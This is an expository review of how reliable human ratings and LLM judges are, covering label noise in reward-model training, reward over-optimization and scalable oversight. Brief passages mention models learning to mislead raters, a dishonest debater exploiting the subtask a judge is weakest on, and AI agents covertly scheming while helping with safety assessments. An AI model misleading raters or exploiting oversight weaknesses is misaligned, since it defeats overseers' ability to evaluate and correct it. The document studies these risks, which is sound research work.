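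Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model to separate the effect of wording from the quality of the responses. Item response theory comes from educational testing, like the Rasch model. Choi and colleagues treat each version of a prompt as a test question that measures the same underlying quality, θ. The chance that a response scores at least k is

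P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a response has an even chance of scoring k or more. α measures how sharply the scores separate good responses from bad ones. For example, a response whose quality is 0.5 above the threshold has a 73% chance of reaching the score if α is 2, but 62% if α is 1. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but a response's quality, θ, is the same for every version.

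Choi and colleagues applied this to seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. They compared each original prompt with versions containing typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. A judge must pass two tests before they compare it with people:

- Responses that receive the same score should vary in estimated quality by a similar amount under every version of the prompt. The standard deviation of that variance across versions must be less than 10% of its mean.
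- At least 70% of the variance in estimated quality must reflect differences between responses, rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

They then check whether the judge distinguishes as wide a range of quality as people do, and how much its distribution of estimated quality differs from people's.

It makes sense to test a judge's consistency before comparing it with people, because the comparison means little if a typing error can change the result. But the consistency test can miss a change in leniency. If swapping in a synonym raised every score by one point, the same responses would still share a score, and the variance in quality among them would not change. The judge would therefore pass the test, even though more responses would now reach a fixed pass mark.

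### Replacing the judge

Different models disagree with each other far more than repeated runs of one model do. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score emotional-support conversations from 1 to 10. They ran their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, twice, and scored a sample with judges from five model families. Over 2,565 sets of scores, the noise was 0.095 between runs and 1.439 between judges.

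If these figures are variances and the second excludes noise between runs, a single score from one judge has an error variance of 1.534. Averaging an unlimited number of runs of that judge would cut this by 6%, to 1.439. Averaging one score from each of five judges would cut it by 80%, to 0.307, provided the judges' errors were independent. If the figures are standard deviations instead, rerunning one judge helps even less.

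The two kinds of noise had a correlation of only 0.050, so a developer couldn't find the conversations that judges disagree on by looking for those that a single judge rates inconsistently.

Some of the disagreement came from vague criteria. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the scoring guide around things a judge could count, the spread between the stronger judges fell by 85%, though a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed. The problem is similar when raters read "helpful" in different ways. Counting makes labels more uniform, but what is easy to count may not be what makes a conversation supportive.

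The choice of judge can also change which AI system ranks higher. In the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems. The judges' rankings had a median correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from human votes (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings), but individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. On single contests, their median kappa with the human vote was 0.22. Noise in the votes lowers this figure, because each contest had one voter, but it can't easily explain the wide range between judges, since Han compared all of them with the same votes.

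Many developers check a result by repeating it with a judge from another provider. Han found that when two inexpensive judges agreed on a conclusion, it matched the human conclusion 10 percentage points more often than a single judge's conclusion did. The gain came from filtering out one judge that matched people poorly. When that judge was part of the pair, the two agreed on a conclusion for only 35% of the comparisons.

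### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows how much an AI judge can disagree with people even when its own scores are consistent. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two judges that run on a personal computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times using the same written guide.

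| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score minus the human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Correlation with the human average on mathematics | 0.026 | 0.506 |

The people's scores correlated with each other's at 0.967 on average, and the mean of all nine people's scores had a reliability of 0.996. Noise in the human average therefore can't explain the low correlations, though it might for the three psychiatrists. Leniency can't explain them either, because it doesn't affect a correlation. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its own scores more often than Qwen2.5-7B did but matched people's scores less well.

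Agreement of 0.967 is unusually high for open-ended answers, so other researchers should repeat the comparison with new raters. The judges are also small models that were out of date when Tiwari ran the analysis in September 2026, so their low correlations don't indicate how well a leading model would do.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit, found the same pattern with more judges. Nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed only two. But each judge's scores were biased in their own way, so additional runs made the scores more precise without removing the bias.

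### A perfect scorer with a reliability of 0.52

Some reliability statistics appeal to developers because they need neither human labels nor repeated runs. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that these statistics can describe the set of responses being judged instead of the judge.

Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions and a checklist of ten points for each question. Because Zhu chose which points went into each answer, Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided whether each answer contained each point, and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the points.

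The statistic is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no data. It treats the ten points on the checklist like ten raters, and is high if answers that contain one point tend to contain the others. It was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 even on the correct verdicts.

So a developer who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have to give a perfect scorer the same rating. The coefficient is low because of how Zhu built the answers. Each contains a random selection of points, so the presence of one says little about the presence of another. The correct verdicts on any two points correlate at only 0.098, and the Spearman–Brown formula for ten points gives

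(10 × 0.098) / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52

The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. If the judge had made the same number of errors at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. The judge's errors instead clustered within certain answers and questions, which raised the coefficient. In simulations where Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in completeness, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

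Two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions have similar problems. Depending on the pass mark, one gave the perfect scorer between 0.54 and 0.68, even though all its decisions were correct. The other gave it between 0.75 and 0.85, because it treats the ten points as a sample from a longer checklist and counts the sampling as error.

Zhu makes a related criticism of Choi and colleagues, who take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. The reliability they measure also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. So does Yagubyan's ICC of 0.575 for single scores from GPT-4o-mini. The answers in that study averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little. The two judges' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would give a reliability of about 0.92.

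Zhu recommends also calculating each coefficient on the correct labels, and reporting the judge's errors directly. In this case, the judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained. A developer can tell from these error rates that the judge is too generous, but could not tell this from any value of KR-20.

### Why an AI judge can match the average better than a person

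Many papers justify an AI judge with a *leave-one-out* test. Researchers set aside one human rater, average the others' labels, and see whether the AI judge or the omitted rater is closer to that average. The judge is often closer. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which labels people's stances in discussions, the judge was closer in 36 of 160 cases, the omitted rater was closer in 10, and the rest were ties.

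Part of the judge's advantage comes from having less occasion noise, so such a result is weaker evidence than it seems that the judge understands people better than they understand each other. The table shows how well different labels would correlate with the average of an unlimited panel and with the labels of one person on it. The assumed panel has a single-rater reliability of 0.27, like the psychiatrists' pooled scores, with personal views accounting for 33% of the variance and occasion noise for 40%.

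| | Correlation with the panel's average | Correlation with one person's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, asked once | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Another person, averaged over many repeats | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| AI judge with no occasion noise but a personal view as strong as a person's | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| AI judge that always gives the panel's average | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The AI judge in the third row differs from the shared view as much as any person does. It scores 0.67 to a person's 0.52 only because the person had one attempt. Even the perfect judge in the last row reaches only the noise ceiling for one person's labels.

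Averaging human labels also improves their agreement with AI labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that AI labels generally match the human majority better than they match individual people. It also finds that the majority label of several AI models matches individual people better than a typical single model's label does.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) reports results from two tasks that are consistent with this account. In one, people and a pair of AI judges estimated how much confidence a chatbot's answer expressed in a claim. When one person was left out, the AI pair's estimates correlated at 0.72 with the consensus of the other raters, compared with 0.51 for the left-out person's estimates. In the other task, which concerned the belief implied by a user's message, the correlations were 0.82 for the AI pair and 0.77 for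 the left-out person.

The AI pair had a large lead in the first task and a small one in the second, perhaps because individual human labels were noisier in the first. There, the pair correlated at 0.54 with single human labels and at 0.77 with the consensus of about 4.6 labels per item. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that increase implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.35. The same calculation for the second task gives about 0.77. Besides being stable, the judges tracked the human average in the first task, where their correlation with it would be about 0.91 after correcting for noise. Yet they explained only 29% of the variance in individual labels.

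Papers often make the judge look better by comparing its agreement with an *average* to the agreement between two *individuals*. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that an AI judge of persuasive arguments matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed only 56.0% of the time. On average, 65.2% of raters sided with the majority, so a typical person also matched it more often than 56.0%. If the judge's matches didn't depend on how divided the raters were, it would agree with a randomly chosen person about 57% of the time:

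0.720 × 0.652 + 0.280 × 0.348 = 0.57

This is almost the same as the agreement between two people. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because the judge tended to agree with larger majorities.

In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the mean of three AI judges correlated at 0.78 with the mean of three people. The paper describes this as at least as high as the correlation of 0.71 between individual people. But if individuals correlate at 0.71, the means of two three-person panels should correlate at about 0.88, so the AI panel did worse than a second human panel would. Single AI judges also matched single people less well (0.65) than people matched each other. The five-judge panel of Huang and colleagues reached about 0.84, which they compared with human agreement of about 0.45. The average of five people who agreed at 0.45 would have a reliability of 0.80.

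Comparisons with individuals avoid this problem. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether responses broke a given rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and individual people, and 0.76 between people.

An AI judge that matches the average rating may consistently side with the same people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates two groups of raters with different views and tests whether an AI judge could replace a rater. A judge that follows the larger group usually passes, but one that follows the smaller group rarely does when the larger group dominates the pool. Even a judge that answers at random can pass if agreement between people is below 0.1, because nobody predicts the others well. The paper recommends the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

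The result also depends on whose majority researchers use. The three judges in *Whose Gold?* agreed with the crowd workers' majority 2 to 4 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority.

Accuracy against the majority also falls where people are divided. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item. On yes-or-no questions, the judge matched the most common label 93% of the time when all five agreed, 80% when three or four agreed, and about 76% when only two people chose that label. On the contested items, a mismatch may mean only that the judge agreed with the other raters. A judge given examples of one person's scores, like those Hirota and colleagues tested, is a better candidate for predicting that person's labels.

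### Panels that repeat the same mistakes

Since judges differ so much, averaging several of them seems a good remedy. How much it helps depends on how often they are wrong about the same items. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains as much independent evidence as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0, ten judges count as ten. With ρ at 1, they count as one. However many judges a developer adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ.

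| | Judges in the panel | Average correlation of errors | Independent judges they are worth | Limit for a panel of any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A unanimous verdict can therefore be much less certain than it looks.

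Using models from different developers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data using 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges, finds an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel of 21 still did better than any of its members. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors. Two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The 0.21 in the table comes from applying the formula to this paper's results.

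Repeated votes from one judge add the least. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Predictions of panel accuracy on this benchmark were typically off by 8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes, and by less than one point when they allowed for the correlation.

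Judges' errors can be correlated because the judges share a bias or because the labels used to score them are wrong. Studies count errors against labels they treat as correct, so if a person mislabelled an item, every good judge will appear to be wrong about it. Han found that judges often disagreed with the human vote on the same contests, but had only one vote per contest and so could not tell a shared bias from a careless voter. Several labels from different people on each item, with some repeats, would help to distinguish the two.

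Agreement between AI judges can't show that they are accurate, because shared biases also raise agreement. Tiwari's two judges, which came from different developers, correlated at 0.531 with each other but only at 0.275 and 0.340 with people. In *M-GATE*, AI judges correlated at 0.83 with each other and 0.65 with individual people. Adding more such judges would bring the panel's average rating closer to that of the average AI judge, which may differ from that of the average person.

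## How rating noise affects a model trained on it

A reward model can learn which of two responses is better from labels that are often wrong, provided the errors are random. Random errors do more harm once developers select responses for high scores or train a model to produce them. Systematic errors do harm both when the reward model is trained and when its scores are used.

### Random flips

Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A to response B, and each label has an independent chance e of recording the opposite of what the rater prefers. Labels for A then come from people who prefer A and label correctly, and from people who prefer B and slip. The observed share is

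(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as e is below 0.5, the response that most raters prefer still gets most of the labels, but its lead over 50% shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true size.

An error rate e of 0.20 would explain the 68% repeat rate in the small retest of ChatGPT answers. At that rate, the preferred answer's lead shrinks to 0.6 of its true size, so a true share of 90% appears as 74%, and a true share of 55% appears as 53%.

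Detecting the smaller lead takes more labels. For n labels, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 0.5/√n. If developers want the lead to be twice the standard error, they need 400 labels to detect 55% but about 1,100 to detect 53%. The ratio, 1/0.6² or about 2.8, is the same for any near-even pair. It is higher for clearer pairs, but about 13 labels would be enough for the pair that appears as 74%.

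Pairs don't get 1,100 labels each in practice, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so the size of the whole dataset matters in much the same way. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a version of this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. Its upper bound on the gap between the trained model and the best one is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same guarantee therefore takes 2.8 times as many labels at e = 0.20 as with noise-free labels, and 25 times as many at e = 0.40.

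The guarantee applies to a corrected loss. Ordinary DPO fits the shrunken shares, as *ROPO* (2024) proves. The correction uses the loss for the recorded label, L(recorded), and the loss for the opposite label, L(opposite):

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(opposite)] / (1 − 2e)

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over random flips. The developer has to know e, or try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

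Without a correction, flips compress large gaps most. At a flip rate of e = 0.20, no response can be expected to win more than 80% of its labels, so a Bradley–Terry model can't fit a gap above ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.57, and a true gap of 5 becomes 1.36. If everyone compares all the pairs equally often, flips move each response's average win rate toward 50% by the same proportion, so the Borda order stays the same however many responses there are.

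Liu and colleagues cite estimates of e above 20% for several real datasets, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts it at 39% for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. If all of that 39% were random flipping, near-even pairs would need about 20 times as many labels as they would without noise. But some of the labels that look like noise may reflect a minority view.

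*RLTHF* (2025) shows why labelling errors are hard to tell apart from minority preferences. It reversed the labels that a reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of a summarization dataset. Models trained on the changed data with DPO had higher win rates, and the paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible, but reversing minority labels would also make the data more uniform, which might well raise win rates too.

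### Experiments with added noise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion took 33%. By the flip formula, gaps should halve at 25% for near-even pairs and at a lower percentage for clear ones, so the larger model's gap shrank less than expected.

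Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, and the smaller model was still above 61% with 30% swapped. Wu considers this a hidden danger, because developers who watch only accuracy would notice nothing. But accuracy depends on which of two rewards is higher, and random flips are expected to preserve that order. If the order is right, a smaller gap between the rewards is not necessarily harmful.

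Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then had each reward model pick the answer it scored highest. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on random choice. At 50% they were necessarily no better than random, because the labels contained no information. Every reward model still gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. Wu judged the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels, so the results show how far the other models departed from that one, not what people would think of the answers.

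A noise percentage can refer to the share of labels reversed or the share replaced with random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used random replacement. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so replacing half of the labels does roughly as much damage as reversing a quarter. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, the score fell from 0.843 with the original labels to 0.804 with 25% random labels and 0.757 with 50%. With only random labels, it was 0.532, about the level of guessing.

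Noise does more harm if it is concentrated on certain items. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the reward models lost almost everything they had learned, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less damage. Wu takes this as a warning about real raters, who are most likely to waver on close pairs. But a rater who is guessing will be wrong only half the time, while Wu made every label on these pairs wrong, which is e = 1 in the formula and reverses every preference.

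Milder uneven noise can still change a ranking. Suppose response A beats the alternatives 70% of the time, but it is technical and raters flip 30% of its labels. Response B beats them 60% of the time, and raters flip only 5% of its labels. A's observed win rate is 58% and B's is 59%, so B ranks higher, even though both still win most of their comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested noise that varies by item. Ordinary DPO and a related method, SimPO, deteriorated fastest as flips increased, and a method that estimates a flip probability for each item did best.

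Wu also tested for *choice blindness*, failing to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. In 200 cases the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they noticed only 9% of these switches. Asking raters for written reasons is therefore a weak check on their labels. But the switch came after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show how often the original choices were wrong.

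### Selecting the highest scores

Treat a score as quality (the item effect) plus random error. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the error happened to be in its favour, and the highest scorers have usually had some of both. If quality and error are roughly normally distributed,

expected quality above average = reliability × score above average

The table applies this to a case where a developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses. One rater's labels have a standard deviation of 1 point. Their reliability is 0.27, so the mean of eleven raters' labels has a reliability of 0.80.

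| | One rater | Mean of eleven raters | Perfect measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected score above average | 2.51 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Winner's expected quality above average | 0.68 | 1.17 | 1.30 |

A developer who trusted the single rater's scores would expect a gain of 2.5 points and get about 0.7. With eleven raters the gain is larger and the score exaggerates it much less. (For the one rater herself, the gain may be larger than 0.68, because some of what counts as error here is her own taste.)

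A reward model's score is a prediction based on many labels rather than one person's, so much of the raters' random noise has already cancelled out. But the model makes its own errors, and training searches through far more than 100 responses for ones that score highly.

With normal distributions, the real gain is smaller than the apparent one but never becomes a loss, whereas actual training can make a model worse. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), people judged a model at two points in its training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model had improved after 79 steps but was much worse after 158, although its reward kept rising. So the relation between reward and quality must have been different for the responses that training eventually found. Models can also learn to mislead the raters. In a separate test,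 adding 15% label noise to the reward model's data lowered the final quality, as measured by a reference reward model, for every training algorithm tested.

### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

If several people rate each item in a pool, developers can estimate in advance how much optimizing a *proxy* will raise quality. A proxy is a score that can come from a reward model, an AI judge or a single rater. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) describes this method, called PACE.

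PACE represents optimization as a change in how much each item counts. An item's weight is proportional to e^(t × proxy score). At t = 0 all items count equally, and as t rises the high scorers dominate. RLHF with a penalty for departing from the original model would ideally have the same effect. The strength of the optimization is d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the original ones, which is 0 if nothing has changed. The theorem states that for small d,

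gain in human-judged quality ≈ A√d + Bd

A = √2 × (covariance of quality and proxy) / (standard deviation of proxy)

The term A√d is the same regression toward the average as before. Optimization of strength d raises the average proxy score by about √(2d) standard deviations, and quality rises more the more closely it is related to the proxy. If the proxy is quality plus independent error, the expected gain in quality is the reliability times the rise in the proxy score. B corrects for curvature. A negative B means that the gain is starting to level off, usually because the highest-scoring outputs are not as good as a straight line would predict.

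To test PACE, the researchers used one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the remaining raters' scores as the target, so that the proxy rater's own errors couldn't inflate the measured gain. They tested it on summaries (SummEval), machine translations (WMT) and stories (OpenMEVA). For the summaries, they also tried GPT-4o's scores as the proxy. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items, predicted the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows results in each dataset's own units at d = 0.10, the strongest optimization they checked.

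| | Summaries, one rater as proxy | Summaries, GPT-4o as proxy | Translations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.215 | 0.068 | 0.852 | 0.333 |
| Average error, A and B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| Average error, A only | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.130 | 0.016 |
| Average error, reliability-only formula | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.623 | 0.021 |

When a human rater served as the proxy, the full forecast was off by 4% to 10% of the gain. Simpler methods that fitted a curve directly to the same ratings were about as accurate.

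Choi and colleagues conclude from the last row that reliability alone doesn't determine the gain. That is right for a proxy such as GPT-4o, which can be perfectly stable and still disagree with people. But their reliability-only formula replaces the covariance in A with the variance of the other raters' average, which includes those raters' noise and stays large even if the proxy is random. When the proxy is a human rater and raters' errors are independent, the covariance estimates the item variance. The "A only" row is therefore a better test of reliability times score, and its error was 5% to 15% of the gain.

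These tests used very weak optimization. At d = 0.10, the average proxy score rises by about 0.45 standard deviations. Picking the better of two responses corresponds to a d of about 0.19, and picking the best of 100 to 3.6. Of 2,101 cases in which the researchers considered picking the best of several items, only four were within the range they had checked.

PACE was also tested on a small language model trained with DPO. One reward model chose the training pairs, and another stood in for human judges. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. PACE's predictions missed it by 0.017 on average, hardly better than predicting no gain. The method is more useful for checking whether a proxy points in the right direction than for predicting the result of a full training run.

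### Errors that more labels do not remove

Unlike the random errors considered so far, errors that favor one response can make the wrong result more likely as labels are added. Suppose 55% of raters would prefer response A on a careful reading, but 15% of all labels go to response B because it is longer, whatever the rater would prefer. A then gets an average of 0.85 × 0.55 = 47% of the labels. B has about a 74% chance of winning the majority with 100 labels, and a 98% chance with 1,000.

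Such errors can come from outside the raters. Wu describes a bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that went unnoticed for months until someone found it by reading the data. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Working conditions can also cause such errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, but does not show, that raters' state during labelling could shift many of their labels in the same direction.

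Optimization makes the problem worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into true quality and a spurious feature that raters favoured. If the two are correlated in the preference data, the reward predicts quality well there. But a model trained on that reward can raise its score through the spurious feature alone, and the paper gives an example in which this makes the model's outputs less acceptable than before.

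Random noise can make a reward model rely more on features such as length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's reward and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. The swaps removed the information about quality without favouring long answers, and the model's remaining preferences were partly for length.

### More raters or more items

A developer who can afford 1,000 labels could have ten people label each of 100 items or one person label each of 1,000 items. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

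One label per item is usually best for finding out which of two systems is more accurate. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves this for systems that give yes-or-no answers, provided the budget is large enough. If raters are right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which increases the expected difference between the systems' measured accuracies by a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73, which helps more. The rule can fail if raters' mistakes favour the worse system or if new items are expensive.

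Collecting a single label per item assumes that each item has a right answer, and it tells developers little about how opinion divides. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used five sets of labels, including the DICES safety ratings, to simulate comparisons between a system that reproduces human labels perfectly and one whose answers are partly random. The best number of raters per item was usually one or two for measuring accuracy against the majority label, but at least 40 for a measure of how closely a system matches the whole distribution of labels. In every dataset, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough to distinguish the two systems on at least one measure.

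These results are too limited to be firm recommendations for a particular project. For the match with the distribution in DICES, 500 labels were enough, and the clearest result came from 80 raters per item. At that rate, 500 labels cover only six conversations, far too few to represent everything a chatbot might be asked. The narrowest confidence interval for the same measure came from seven raters per item. The simulations also treated every label as if it came from a new person.

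One person usually labels many items, and her leniency affects all of them. For this reason, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of raters when they resampled real data in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. For social-media comments that the same people had rated in batches, the number of labels needed to compare accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They advise dataset builders to consider more raters per item.

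Selecting individual responses requires each score to be reliable. In the earlier example, a developer with 1,100 labels could have eleven raters score each of 100 responses and expect the selected response to be 1.17 points above average. If one rater scored each of 1,100 responses instead, the expected gain would be only 0.88 points, despite the much wider choice.

The evidence is mixed on whether it is better to relabel old examples or add new ones when labels are noisy. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found that the noisier the labels on images of handwritten digits, the more it helped to relabel old images instead of adding new ones. But Dorner and Hardt cite evidence that new examples work better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that the best choice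 between good and weak labels depends on the budget. When good labels cost $1 each and weak ones $0.10, it was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, only good ones with more than $1,024, and a mixture in between.

Developers can also collect one label for most training items and a second label for a small subset, such as 300 items. They can reuse those ratings to check any reward model or AI judge that scores the same items.

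## Scalable oversight that rests on individual human judgements

A rater can score an answer about insomnia because she can read it and has some idea of what good advice looks like. A long proof, or research an AI system carried out over several weeks, is much harder for her to judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly when people can't efficiently judge what it does. Most proposed methods break a hard question into easier ones that people should be able to judge. Someone still has to judge the easier questions, and one wrong judgement can make the answer to the original question wrong.

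### Where each method needs a person

*Decomposition* splits a large question into subtasks, has people check them, and combines their verdicts. To review a report on a new drug, for example, one person might check the dosage calculations and another might check how the report accounts for patients who dropped out of the trial. A person must judge each subtask that a machine can't check, and must also judge whether the subtasks cover everything that matters.

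In *assisted evaluation*, a person judges the whole output with help from an AI critic that points out possible flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which such criticism helped people find mistakes in summaries and code. The critics also reported flaws that did not exist, so the person has to decide which criticisms are right.

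In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) studies recursive debates, which combine debate with decomposition. One debater supports an answer with smaller claims and the other disputes one of them. They repeat this until they reach a disputed claim that a person can judge, and the judge decides only that claim.

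Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with having judges answer without help, but it used AI models in place of human judges.

### Ten subtasks that must all be right

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten subtasks, and a wrong verdict on any of them makes the conclusion unreliable. A judge who is right about each subtask 80% of the time will get all ten right with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

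A panel does much better if its members make their mistakes independently. The majority of five such judges is right when five, four or three of them are right:

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The chance that the majority is right on all ten subtasks is then 0.942¹⁰, or 55%.

This is an instance of the *Condorcet jury theorem* (1785). Suppose each judge has the same chance p of being right on a yes-or-no question, and the judges err independently. As the panel grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches one if p is above one half, and zero if p is below one half.

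The theorem is the best reason for optimism about unreliable judges, because they only need to be right more often than chance. About 59 judges who are each right 60% of the time would match the five judges who are each right 80% of the time. Such a large panel is expensive, but developers could reserve large panels for the few subtasks that matter most.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet, because judges may have learned the same mistaken fact or fallen for the same misleading argument. Suppose each subtask has a 10% chance of misleading every judge, and judges are right 89% of the time on the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%, but panels now help much less. The table shows the chance of getting all ten subtasks right.

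| Judges per subtask | All errors independent | One subtask in ten misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 11% |
| Majority of five | 55% | 31% |
| Majority of eleven | 89% | 35% |
| Unlimited panel | 100% | 35% |

The limit of 35% is 0.9¹⁰, the chance that none of the ten subtasks is misleading. As a panel grows, its verdict on each subtask approaches the view of most of the pool, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of subtasks on which most of the pool is right. Individual accuracy is a poor guide to that share. If judges average 80%, the majority could be right on every subtask, or on just over 60% of them if opinion is almost evenly split on the rest. To estimate that share, developers need many people's verdicts on the same subtasks, including some with known answers.

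Recursive debate saves labour because the judge decides only one subtask, but it doesn't avoid this limit. A dishonest debater can dispute the subtask on which the judge is most likely to be wrong. With ten subtasks, the chance that at least one of them misleads everyone is 65%.

AI judges cannot easily replace an independent human panel, because their errors tend to coincide. Yang and colleagues found that even panels drawn from different model families did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

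### Subtasks that remain hard

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods of scalable oversight rest on the doubtful assumption that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every subtask. They are concerned about a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Each generation of agents would help produce a safety assessment of the next one, an estimate of the probability that it isn't *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues think such an assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

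A task is called *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. A safety assessment might involve deciding how relevant an experiment on a specially built model is to whether a different, more capable system is scheming. Breaking the assessment into parts doesn't remove this question, and experts may well disagree about it.

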